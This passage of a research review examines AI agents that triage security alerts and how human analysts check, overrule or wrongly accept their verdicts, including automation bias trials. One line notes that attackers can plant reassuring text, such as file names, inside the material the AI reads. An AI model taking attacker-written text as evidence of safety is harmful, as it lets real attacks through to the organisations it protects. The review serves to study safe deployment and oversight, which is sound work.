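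The results improved when Canale used better detection rules and limited what the AI could close. A fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the AI could close the rest only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the AI decided, and the AI missed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 23. Much of the improvement came from taking decisions away from the AI. The simulations contained far more attacks than a real company of that size would see.

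AI tools can also err toward raising false alarms. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, on simulated incidents. The agent missed only 14 of 475 attacks but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. On the 10,000-alert queue, that rate would produce about 2,660 false alarms. An agent like this is fairly safe to trust when it closes an alert, but analysts would have many false alarms to review.

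### Facts that are missing from the logs

AI tools reach some wrong verdicts because they lack facts that no log contains. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok et al., 2026) describes two companies that each have an online storage folder flagged as publicly readable. One folder holds images for a public website, so the warning doesn't matter. The other holds payment records, and the right verdict depends on a signed document in which the company accepted the risk for a temporary project. The two folders have identical technical settings, so an AI that sees only the settings will get at least one wrong.

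Missing context of this kind often causes false alarms or uncertain verdicts, as with the university SOC's tunnel alerts, but it can also hide attacks. A normal-looking login is suspicious if the employee left the company last month, and only the personnel records would show that. When one of Canale's experiments removed a smaller Gemini model's access to tables of facts such as who owned each device, the share of attacks that reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms.

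Giving the AI the organization's documents helps, but documents go out of date. A risk acceptance may have expired, or someone may have changed the system since an auditor described it. Yavin and colleagues cite research showing that language models often rely on a retrieved document even when it conflicts with other evidence. Their system stores the source and date of each claim, and an agent using it flagged the conflict in 97% of tests with outdated findings. They work for Sola Security, which develops this technology, and they tested it in only one environment.

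Attackers can also write some of the text that the AI reads, such as file names and web requests, so a reassuring explanation inside an alert shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

### What the AI should need before it closes an alert

The AI should close an alert only when it has evidence that the activity is safe. A record that explains the activity can be that evidence if it matches the details of the event. For example, a scheduled security scan can explain an alert if it came from the same machine at the same time, but not an alert from a different machine later that day.

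A search that finds nothing can be evidence that no attack happened, but only if an attack would probably have left a record where the AI searched. The AI needs to confirm that the search ran properly and that the log covers the right machines and period. If the alert itself contains signs of an attack, the AI shouldn't dismiss them because a search elsewhere found nothing.

This is stricter than AIDA's rule, which also allows closure when nothing in the alert looks abnormal. A login with a stolen password can look completely normal, so before closing a login alert, the AI should have to check something that would differ if the account were stolen, such as whether the login came from a device the employee normally uses.

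*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) offers a practical way to enforce such a rule. For each type of decision, someone lists the evidence the AI must have. The AI then labels each item as found, searched for but not found, unavailable because of an error, or out of date. It can't treat a failed lookup as a "no", and an empty result counts as a "no" only if someone has established that the source covers the question. If a required item is unresolved, the AI must name what is missing and either withhold its verdict or escalate. *GroundEval* (2026) applies a similar standard when it tests agents. An agent that correctly reports that something didn't happen must also have checked the places where a record of it would be.

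For the alert about certutil, the Windows program that can encode a file as text, the questions on the list might be who ran the command, what the file contained, and whether the computer sent it anywhere afterwards. If an administrator ran it on a certificate file as part of a recorded change, the AI can close the alert. If the AI finds no outgoing transfer but the laptop was on a home network that the SOC doesn't monitor, it hasn't answered the third question. Unless something else explains the command, it should escalate the alert and say that the network records are missing.

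Requiring this evidence will send analysts more alerts, and overloaded analysts miss attacks too. In a SOC with poor logs, the AI might be able to close very few alerts. How much evidence to require depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with the analyst time spent on the extra alerts. But if the AI repeatedly can't close alerts because the same log is missing, the SOC can start collecting that log, which is better than letting the AI assume it would have been empty.

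## When analysts overrule the AI

An override replaces one party's verdict or recommended action with the other's. When analysts override an AI, they nearly always replace its conclusion with a less alarming one. They often have good reasons, but the field studies so far haven't checked whether any of the overruled alerts were attacks.

### What analysts keep and what they remove

The most detailed record comes from the university SOC and its AI tool, the Companion. Banstola and colleagues based the tool on what they learned during 14 months of fieldwork there. For the last four months, they offered it to other analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. The 108 tickets in their comparison date from late April to the end of July 2026, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of them.

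Analysts kept at least some of the AI's text on 91% of tickets, its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. The last two figures depend heavily on the 38 drafts with a benign verdict. Analysts accepted all 38, and these drafts recommended doing nothing, so analysts had no action to remove.

| AI's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst changed the verdict | Analyst removed the recommended action |
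|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 8 | 10 |

On the other 70 tickets, analysts changed the verdict 51% of the time and removed the action 49% of the time.

Banstola and colleagues found no ticket where an analyst added an action that the AI hadn't recommended. This count may miss actions that analysts asked the AI to add. In one conversation, an analyst told the Companion to change its report to block the tunnel service's domain.

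Most overrides took very little editing. The researchers scored how much of each draft's wording survived in the filed report. A report written from scratch scores about 50%, since it mentions the same addresses and machines. The median score was 96.7%, and 94.2% on the tickets where the analyst removed the recommended action. On 20 tickets, the analyst pasted in the draft nearly whole and changed only the recommendation. The median fell to 67.9% on the seven tickets that the AI labeled malicious and the analyst labeled benign.

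A filed report often combines evidence from the AI with a conclusion from the analyst, and a later reader can't tell which parts came from the AI. On 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the AI's statement of uncertainty, so a reader will see a benign verdict and won't know there was any doubt.

Analysts also rarely told the AI what they disagreed with. They sent it follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, mostly to ask for raw evidence, a different format or a step it had skipped. They gave it missing information about the university on just three tickets.

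### Facts that the AI didn't have

The Cloudflare tunnel alerts account for 15 of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign. The AI's uncertainty was reasonable, because no log or database it could check showed how common tunnels are on that campus.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. One SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

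In other cases, the fact exists in a record but the AI doesn't find it. On 12 of the university's tickets, the Companion's lookups failed to identify the device or user, or to retrieve the content of the traffic, and the analyst added the missing information by hand.

These reasons for overruling the AI aren't equally strong. A backup schedule can explain a particular transfer if the machine, time and destination all match. Knowing that students often run tunnels makes any one tunnel less suspicious, but it doesn't show who set it up. That explanation fits a student's own laptop well but doesn't fit a payroll server at all. The published counts don't separate analysts who checked the owner from those who recognized the alert and closed it.

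Asking the person involved would often be the surest check, but it is slow. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that two researchers spent inside a multinational company's SOC. Analysts there often needed a user to confirm that some activity was legitimate, and replies could take so long that the SOC had to lock an account over what turned out to be a false alarm. An analyst under such pressure may well rely on how similar alerts turned out before. That usually works, but it also led analysts in the Dutch experiment to dismiss a malware alert because its type of rule was "never interesting".

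Because the analysts mostly didn't share their reasons, the Companion would leave the next tunnel alert uncertain too. They could have added to its instructions that tunnels are normal on campus, but that would also cover an attacker's tunnel. An AI that learned from the analysts' final verdicts could likewise learn to dismiss an attacker's tunnel. It would be safer to tell the AI which kinds of machines and owners the explanation applies to, and have it check those.

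### When one says malicious and the other says benign

On seven tickets, the AI's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues count one of them as a clear mistake by the AI. On that ticket, the Companion treated a malware sample from the alert's background links as if it had been on the machine. It still named the malware as the cause after writing in its draft that it had found no matching activity on the machine.

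The researchers consider the other six judgment calls. Five depended on how much an outside address's clean reputation should count against a rule that matched an attack. A clean reputation is fairly weak evidence, especially when the address belongs to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as it did in four of these cases. Anyone can rent a server from those companies, and a reputation service can only list an address after someone has noticed it being used for harm.

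The analysts' better argument in those four cases was that the firewall had already blocked the traffic. That is a reason to take no action, but it doesn't make the traffic benign. Analysts made this distinction on the two tickets where they kept a malicious verdict and removed only an action that was no longer needed, so the same SOC seems to have labeled blocked attacks as malicious in some cases and benign in others.

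Some conflicts are much easier to resolve because one side hasn't looked at the decisive evidence. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou give an example in an earlier workshop paper on the Companion, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (2026). An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request, because a rule had matched the word "reverse", which is also a database function. Based on the rule match and the outside address's bad reputation, the AI called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the web server.

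The analyst, one of the researchers, told the AI to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an ordinary image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and nothing else in the request resembled a database command. The AI changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

This override was well founded because it relied on a new fact that another analyst could look up later. The disputes over blocked traffic had no such fact to settle them.

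### Evidence that analysts can check

At first, the university's analysts hardly used the Companion. It gave them the results of its lookups as text, and they had no quick way to tell a real result from one the language model had made up. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which defeated the purpose of the tool.

The researchers then changed the software so that each lookup also opened the source's web page and saved a screenshot. Banstola and colleagues point out that the model could only write text, so it couldn't have faked the image. The analysts were also used to attaching such screenshots to their own reports.

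The analysts' behavior seemed to change a lot. The median share of the draft's wording that they kept rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, and they kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets. They used the Companion on 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four.

The comparison of wording is very weak, though, because analysts had closed only three tickets with the Companion before the change, so the median for that period is the score of a single ticket. The rise in use is somewhat better evidence, and the researchers noticed a change in the analysts' attitude at the time. But the analysts were also getting more familiar with the tool, and the researchers revised its default instructions in July. No group went without screenshots, so we can't say how much of the rise the screenshots caused.

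A screenshot shows that a lookup happened and what it returned, but not whether the lookup was relevant. In the ticket with the malware mix-up, the Companion looked up the sample on VirusTotal, a service that reports whether antivirus tools consider a file or address malicious. A screenshot of that page would be genuine but would show nothing about the machine in the alert. Screenshots also can't show searches that the AI should have run but didn't, and such omissions led to many of the missed attacks in earlier tests.

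Still, being able to trace a claim to its source does help. On one ticket, the Companion named a tunnel address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The address looked real, with the usual four words joined by hyphens, and the analyst discovered it was invented only after asking where it came from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed alert, but one case is weak evidence for that.

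Practitioners disagree about how much explanations help. Many of those interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted an AI to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its verdict. Others said that the sources a model cites aren't always reliable, and that its explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong. Both groups have a point, because an analyst can check a log record or a source page independently of the AI, but well-written reasoning can make a mistake more convincing.

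Checking the AI's work also has to take less time than redoing it. In the workshop paper, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves on eight tickets, each worked once by hand and once with the Companion. The Companion cut the total time by about a third, but the saving was 56% on the four tickets they had already worked by hand and only 4% on the four where they used the Companion first. Whichever method came second had an advantage, so the true saving is probably in between. The researchers had also built the tool, so others may take longer to check its reports.

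### Analysts who write the AI's instructions

The analysts could also write their own instructions for the Companion, including the order of its lookups, when it should drop a line of inquiry and how it should lay out the report. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept more of the draft when they had done so:

| Instructions | Tickets | Median share of the draft's wording kept |
|---|---|---|
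| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that analysts trust the AI more when they can shape it. That may be true, but formatting may explain much of the difference. The revised default, in the middle row, changed only the report's layout, and analysts kept nearly as much of the report's wording as they did when they wrote their own instructions. Analysts also chose which instructions to use, so those who wrote their own may have been keener on the tool to begin with.

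These scores measure wording, so they can't show that the AI's verdicts got better. Custom instructions might make the AI less useful as a check on the analyst. If an analyst tends to stop investigating once a harmless explanation seems to fit, and writes that habit into the instructions, the AI will agree with the analyst more often, including on the alerts where the habit leads to a mistake.

### What analysts want from an AI

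Other studies also find that analysts value an AI's evidence more than its conclusions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. They asked for help with commands in 31% of the queries, usually to find out what a command did, and for help writing or editing text in another 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

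Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want to make the decision themselves. They recommend that AI tools show the relevant evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious". They suggest that some tools could instead set out the evidence for and against each possibility.

The 4% figure is weaker support for this than it seems. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It couldn't investigate an alert, so analysts had little reason to ask for its verdict. An agent that can search the logs is in a much better position to give one. The study also didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether they improved the analysts' decisions.

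The university's results only partly fit the recommendation. Analysts there kept the AI's evidence more often than its conclusions, but they accepted every benign verdict. We don't know if they would have investigated those tickets differently without a label at the top.

Analysts can also lose trust in a tool after a few mistakes. In the eSentire data, one analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months after apparent errors. Dropping the tool is a kind of override too, since the analyst rejects all of its future answers, including the correct ones.

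Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), surveyed 58 security professionals and found that 19% had a high degree of trust in AI recommendations and 34% had partial trust. One respondent trusted AI "for correlation, not for action". The survey recruited through the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn, and it covers older machine learning tools rather than language models, so the percentages may not apply to newer agents.

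Hahn and colleagues' study of a company SOC suggests, more specifically, that analysts need to know which data a tool can access in order to trust it. The researchers and analysts there built tools together that wrote log queries, found machines that had stopped reporting, and looked for the causes of incidents. Early on, analysts complained that they didn't know which data the tools could access. Without that knowledge, an analyst deciding whether to overrule an AI can learn little from a "nothing found" result. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use.

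A fuller account of the same work, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), describes "trust calibration", in which analysts learn through use how far to rely on a tool's output. Calibrated trust seems like the right goal, but continued use doesn't show that analysts have reached it, because they may keep using a tool they trust too much.

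### Whether the overrides were right

Nobody knows how many of the university's overrides were correct, since no independent analyst reworked the tickets. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the AI, and may have held back the unusual ones. The researchers who classed six of the seven outright conflicts as judgment calls had built the tool and worked alongside the analysts.

All seven of those conflicts ended with the analyst taking less action than the AI recommended. The simplest explanation is that the AI overestimated the threat, which is plausible when most alerts are harmless. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed even thought that language models should lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to a person. But an AI designed this way will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm, and analysts will get used to overruling it. They could then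 treat its alarms as they treat those of a noisy detection rule.

Effort could also play a part, since an analyst who changes a verdict to benign can close the ticket, while changing it to malicious creates more work. The university study can't separate the effect of effort from that of good judgment.

The AI model also matters. The Companion mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that the SOC could host on its own hardware to keep sensitive data in-house. A stronger model might not have treated a background link as evidence from the machine, but someone would still have had to give it the information about the students' tunnels.

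None of these studies reports a case in which an analyst overruled an AI agent's malicious verdict and the alert turned out to be a real attack. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of the studies included a later check of the overruled alerts. The closest known case is the 2013 Target breach, which *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents for triage, cites to illustrate the danger of too many alerts. Target's staff took no action on a correct warning, but it came from a malware detector, and they had no AI-written investigation to read and reject.

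Some overrides are probably wrong. In the Dutch experiment, junior analysts working without AI dismissed a third of the alerts that a senior analyst considered worth escalating. That rate may not apply to overrides, both because no AI was involved and because the university's analysts were more experienced. But an analyst who would dismiss a real attack without AI might also dismiss it after reading an AI's warning.

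Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some of the tickets. That would be worth doing, but analysts closed only 33 tickets as benign after the AI had labelled them uncertain or malicious, which is too few to settle how often such overrides miss an attack. If one in 20 overrides misses an attack, there is about an 18% chance that a set of 33 contains no missed attacks. It would take about 59 tickets to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

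## When analysts accept a wrong AI verdict

In a Microsoft trial, when the AI wrongly called a phishing email benign, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of analysts working without AI. To measure this effect, an experiment needs cases with known answers, some wrong AI verdicts, and a comparison group that doesn't see those verdicts, all of which the trial had. The university SOC study couldn't show whether analysts had accepted any wrong AI verdicts.

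### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues. The definition covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's bad advice.

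*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the effects of software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without it. People seem to assume that nothing is wrong when a tool gives no warning.

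The two categories overlap in a SOC, because an AI that labels a real attack benign has both failed to flag it and given the analyst bad advice. It's simpler to classify errors by their result. An analyst who accepts a false "benign" verdict misses an attack, and one who accepts a false "malicious" verdict raises a false alarm and may isolate a healthy computer.

Accepting a wrong verdict isn't always automation bias, because the analyst might have made the same mistake alone, as some junior analysts in the Dutch experiment did. To measure the AI's influence, researchers have to compare analysts who see the wrong verdict with analysts who don't.

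### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the 167 analysts came from outside the company. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- **Control** (52 analysts): they saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
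- **Aware** (56 analysts): they saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open its explanation. The emails that the AI called malicious came first.
- **Blind** (59 analysts): they saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them phishing, using screenshots and each email's text, links and attachments. They couldn't change an answer once they had given it. They earned four points for catching a phishing email and one for correctly clearing a legitimate one. Good-faith participants received between $35 and $85, depending on their combined speed and accuracy.

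The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The AI had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono added mistakes. Bono relabeled some phishing emails as benign and attached explanations written for similar harmless emails. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono also labeled some harmless emails malicious. Each analyst's queue contained one mistake of each kind, which made the AI's malicious verdicts 80% correct and its benign verdicts 95% correct. Bono told the aware group both figures.

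The headline result is that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group. But no analyst in the trial actually worked in the way this figure assumes. Bono calculated what would happen if the AI automatically closed every email it judged benign and analysts reviewed only the rest. The figure also assumes an AI that makes no mistakes, although Bono writes that precision and recall of 80% are close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The gain is smaller under less favorable assumptions:

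| AI's precision and recall | Share of emails that are malicious | Phishing found per minute, compared with control | Share of the gain from automatic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The last column shows the same calculation for the blind group. Bono attributes this share to the AI's ordering of the queue, but the order helps mainly because analysts can stop after the emails marked malicious. The AI's verdicts and explanations account for the rest, between 13% and 22%.

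For accuracy, Bono reports a 77% improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. This again assumes a perfect AI. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the improvement is 48%, all of it from fewer false alarms. Average recall was 79% in the control group and 70% with the AI. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates a drop of 4 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant, and concludes that the AI's speed doesn't reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial is too small to rule out a drop of more than 3 points, the limit Bono gave as an example of an acceptable change.

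Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for the control group, and slightly less time on the harmless ones. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes, or the analysts would have judged all 25 emails in about 50 seconds.

### What the planted mistakes did

| Email | Wrong answers when analysts saw the AI's verdict | Wrong answers in the control group |
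|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly labeled malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly labeled benign | 14% | 35% |
| Phishing, falsely labeled benign | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, falsely labeled malicious | 54% | 48% |

The percentages in the third row work out to 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The false "benign" verdict therefore raised the miss rate by about 29 percentage points.

Some of this increase is a reasonable response to good information. Analysts knew that 95% of the AI's benign verdicts were correct, so they had reason to want stronger evidence before disagreeing. The same verdicts also helped them avoid many false alarms on harmless emails. A rough way to separate caution from skill is d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart:

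d′ = z(share of attacks called malicious) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the AI labeled benign, d′ is about 1.2 for analysts who saw the label and 1.3 for those who didn't. So the label seems to have made analysts less willing to call an email malicious without making them much worse at telling malicious emails from benign ones.

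Among the 20 emails labeled benign in each queue, seeing the AI's verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst and caused about 0.29 extra misses. That is a good trade unless missing a phishing email is worse than about 14 false alarms. The trial's scoring penalized a miss only four times as heavily as a false alarm, so analysts who leaned toward the AI were responding sensibly to their incentives. In a real SOC, one successful phishing email can do far more harm than 14 unnecessary investigations.

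The order of the queue could explain part of the difference. The aware group always reached the falsely cleared email after the ones marked malicious, when they may have been tired or expected no more malicious emails. The control group could see it at any point. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts, so its miss rate on these emails would help show whether order mattered, but Bono's table of errors covers only the other two groups.

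The false "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect on false alarms. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts don't accept the AI's malicious verdicts without checking, which fits with the extra time they spent on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one such mistake. The results are compatible with anything from a 13-point drop in false alarms to a 24-point rise, so analysts might still be fairly prone to accepting these verdicts.

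### Whether analysts should review benign verdicts

Bono argues that SOCs should let the AI close the emails it judges benign, because analysts who review them will probably agree with it. But the analysts caught 54% of the planted misses, and they would have caught none if the AI had closed those emails.

If an AI finds 80% of phishing emails, analysts confirm 88% of those, and emails the AI labels benign are closed automatically, recall is about 70%. If analysts also reviewed the emails labeled benign and caught 54% of the phishing the AI missed, recall would rise to about 81%, roughly what the control group achieved without AI.

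The better argument for automatic closure is the time it saves. If 12% of reported emails are malicious and the AI's precision and recall are 80%, about one benign verdict in 37 is wrong. At the speeds in the trial, analysts would spend about two hours reviewing benign verdicts for each extra phishing email they caught. They would find one about every four minutes by reviewing emails marked malicious. A busy SOC might reasonably decide that two hours is too much, especially if it has other defenses against phishing.

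Analysts might also catch fewer of an AI's real mistakes. Bono made the planted misses from phishing emails that the AI had originally caught, and most of the control group caught them too. Emails that an AI misses on its own may also be harder for people to catch. But a real mistake might come with an explanation that is easier to recognize as wrong than one copied from a genuine email.

Applying these results to other alerts is also risky. An analyst can inspect most of the evidence about a reported email in a few minutes, but an alert about a login or a network connection can require searching several systems. That makes the AI's verdict harder to check, so analysts might accept more of its mistakes. A missed intrusion could also do more damage than a missed phishing email.

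Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the full report on the 148-participant test of analyst fatigue, found that people using an AI from the vendor Dropzone were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. The accuracy figures seem to be percentage points, since the report gives scores of 85% and 63% for the case about a Microsoft login service. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* describes the test as Dropzone's own study. According to an excerpt in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the test covered escalated alerts where a person had to validate a malicious finding. Accurate AI help probably does improve analysts' work on such alerts, but we can't infer from this result how they respond to a false "benign" verdict.

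### Whether experience protects people

Bono doesn't report whether experienced analysts were less likely to accept the planted mistakes. Some evidence on the effect of experience comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

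| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm from wrong ratings, because correct ratings may have raised the scores in the middle column. Unlike Bono's trial, it doesn't show how the same people would have done without AI.

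Experience doesn't always have this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, calls the evidence on inexperience, workload and trust inconclusive, and the evidence on time pressure mixed. It also cites older research in which people followed automation when they trusted it more than themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the decision. A SOC therefore shouldn't assume that senior analysts will catch the AI's mistakes, or take the 46% from Bono's trial as a general rate.

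### Explanations

An explanation could help an analyst notice a bad verdict, or it could make the verdict more persuasive. Bono's planted verdicts came with explanations, so the trial can't separate the label's effect from the explanation's. In Bono's example for a benign email, the explanation states that the analysis found no evidence of phishing, then dismisses the sender's unknown reputation because everything else looked legitimate. Such an explanation can sound thorough even if the AI didn't examine the relevant evidence.

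*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. This fits the university SOC's experience with screenshots, which let analysts check a lookup at a glance. A well-written paragraph about why an alert is harmless may take as long to check as the alert itself.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then decided whether to switch. When people with no AI experience had chosen correctly and the AI was wrong, those who saw a text explanation switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. In the same situation, people with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time after seeing a text explanation and 59.0% after seeing a bar chart. The task wasn't a security one, but the difference suggests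 that no single explanation format is safest for everyone.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four formats on simulated alerts. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, and each judged four alerts in each format:

| What participants saw | Correct verdicts | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 12% |
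| Short written reasons | 71% | 18% |
| What would change the AI's verdict | 78% | 19% |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 23% |

An explanation in the third format might be that the alert would have had lower priority if the outside address weren't on a list of known threats, which gives the analyst a specific fact to check. This format took the most effort, but one participant called it the clearest way to test the AI's logic. Participants read the written reasons fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

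These results favor explanations that people can question, but the study is small and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. Nobody worked without explanations, so the study can't show that any format works better than a verdict alone. Rajhans also doesn't separate out the results for alerts the AI got wrong, which would show whether an explanation reduces automation bias. A format can raise average accuracy just by persuading people to accept an AI that is usually right.

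Analysts' stated preferences are a poor guide to how they handle wrong AI verdicts. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept an AI's output even when it was less accurate, provided the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That is reasonable if they check the evidence, but an AI can also give relevant-looking evidence for a wrong verdict. The survey and interviews measured preferences, not how often analysts would check.

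Another option is to show analysts evidence without a verdict. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an AI that picks out the most relevant facts about an alert and shows how each one counts for or against different explanations. They evaluated it mostly in simulations, with software agents playing the analysts, but also tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. When these people saw all the data with no AI, they classified 65.4% of alerts correctly. With only the facts the AI selected, they classified 86.5% correctly and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187.

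The gain disappeared when participants could switch between the selected facts and the full data, and accuracy returned to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so tiredness might explain the drop. No version included a verdict, so the experiment shows that well-chosen evidence can help beginners but not that hiding the verdict made the difference. A chart of evidence that points mostly toward one answer is also close to a verdict.

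### Confidence

An AI can also show how sure it is. This helps only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the alerts it calls benign with 95% confidence are benign. AIDA's investigator, for example, was 95% confident in its false alarm about the mail server.

People respond to confident wording as well as to numbers. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails with help from a small language model, and 24 people judge network traffic with help from GPT-4. None were professional analysts. In the email task, people's odds of following the AI were about 4.8 times as high when it sounded definite (calculated from the reported logistic regression coefficient of 1.57).

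Across both tasks, people who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice took it in 28 cases and ignored it in 14. In another 8 cases, people gave up a correct answer because the AI was wrong. The AI helped more often than it hurt, but making it sound less certain everywhere could lead people to ignore more of its correct advice, as Tariq and colleagues saw with some cautious but correct answers.

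On the network task, people found 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with GPT-4, which found only half by itself. This suggests a person and an AI can each catch attacks the other would miss. But participants always worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, and each participant judged only two samples with the AI and two without.

Relying on a tool more is often the right choice. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which 865 people used tools that detect phishing websites. People whose trust matched the tool's abilities relied on it more, which helped them avoid phishing sites. A SOC that wants to reduce automation bias should avoid making its analysts distrust a good tool.

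A calibrated confidence score can still mislead an analyst about when to escalate. An alert with a 20% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, but few SOCs would want to close it without looking. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing a recommendation that accounts for the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack.

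The paper's evidence comes only from simulation. The "analysts" are fixed rules that escalate every alert above a certain score, and the study with human participants is only planned. With one of the two detection models, lowering the cutoff from 70% to 9% reduced missed attacks from 32,490 to 2,286 but raised false alarms from 9,285 to 20,396. Lowering a cutoff almost automatically has this effect. We don't know whether real analysts would follow the recommendation, or whether they would stop trusting it after a long run of false alarms.

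Telling analysts how accurate an AI is doesn't solve the problem either. Bono gave the aware group correct figures, and almost half of the group still missed the planted attack. Banstola and colleagues told the university's analysts to treat the Companion's output as decision support, not as an authority. The analysts still accepted every benign draft, though those drafts may all have been right. An analyst who knows that an AI is 95% accurate on average can infer that some benign verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. The AI would be more useful if it pointed out a specific weakness in its case for a verdict, such as a log it couldn't search.

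### Recording the analyst's view first

An analyst could also give a verdict before seeing the AI's, which would require them to look at the evidence first. Researchers call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research that found such measures reduce over-reliance.

Deciding first doesn't stop people from changing a correct answer. Text explanations misled participants 73.3% of the time, even though they had all made their own choice before seeing the AI's. The *ContextBuddy* paper also warns that delaying the AI's advice can lead people to ignore it when it is right, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

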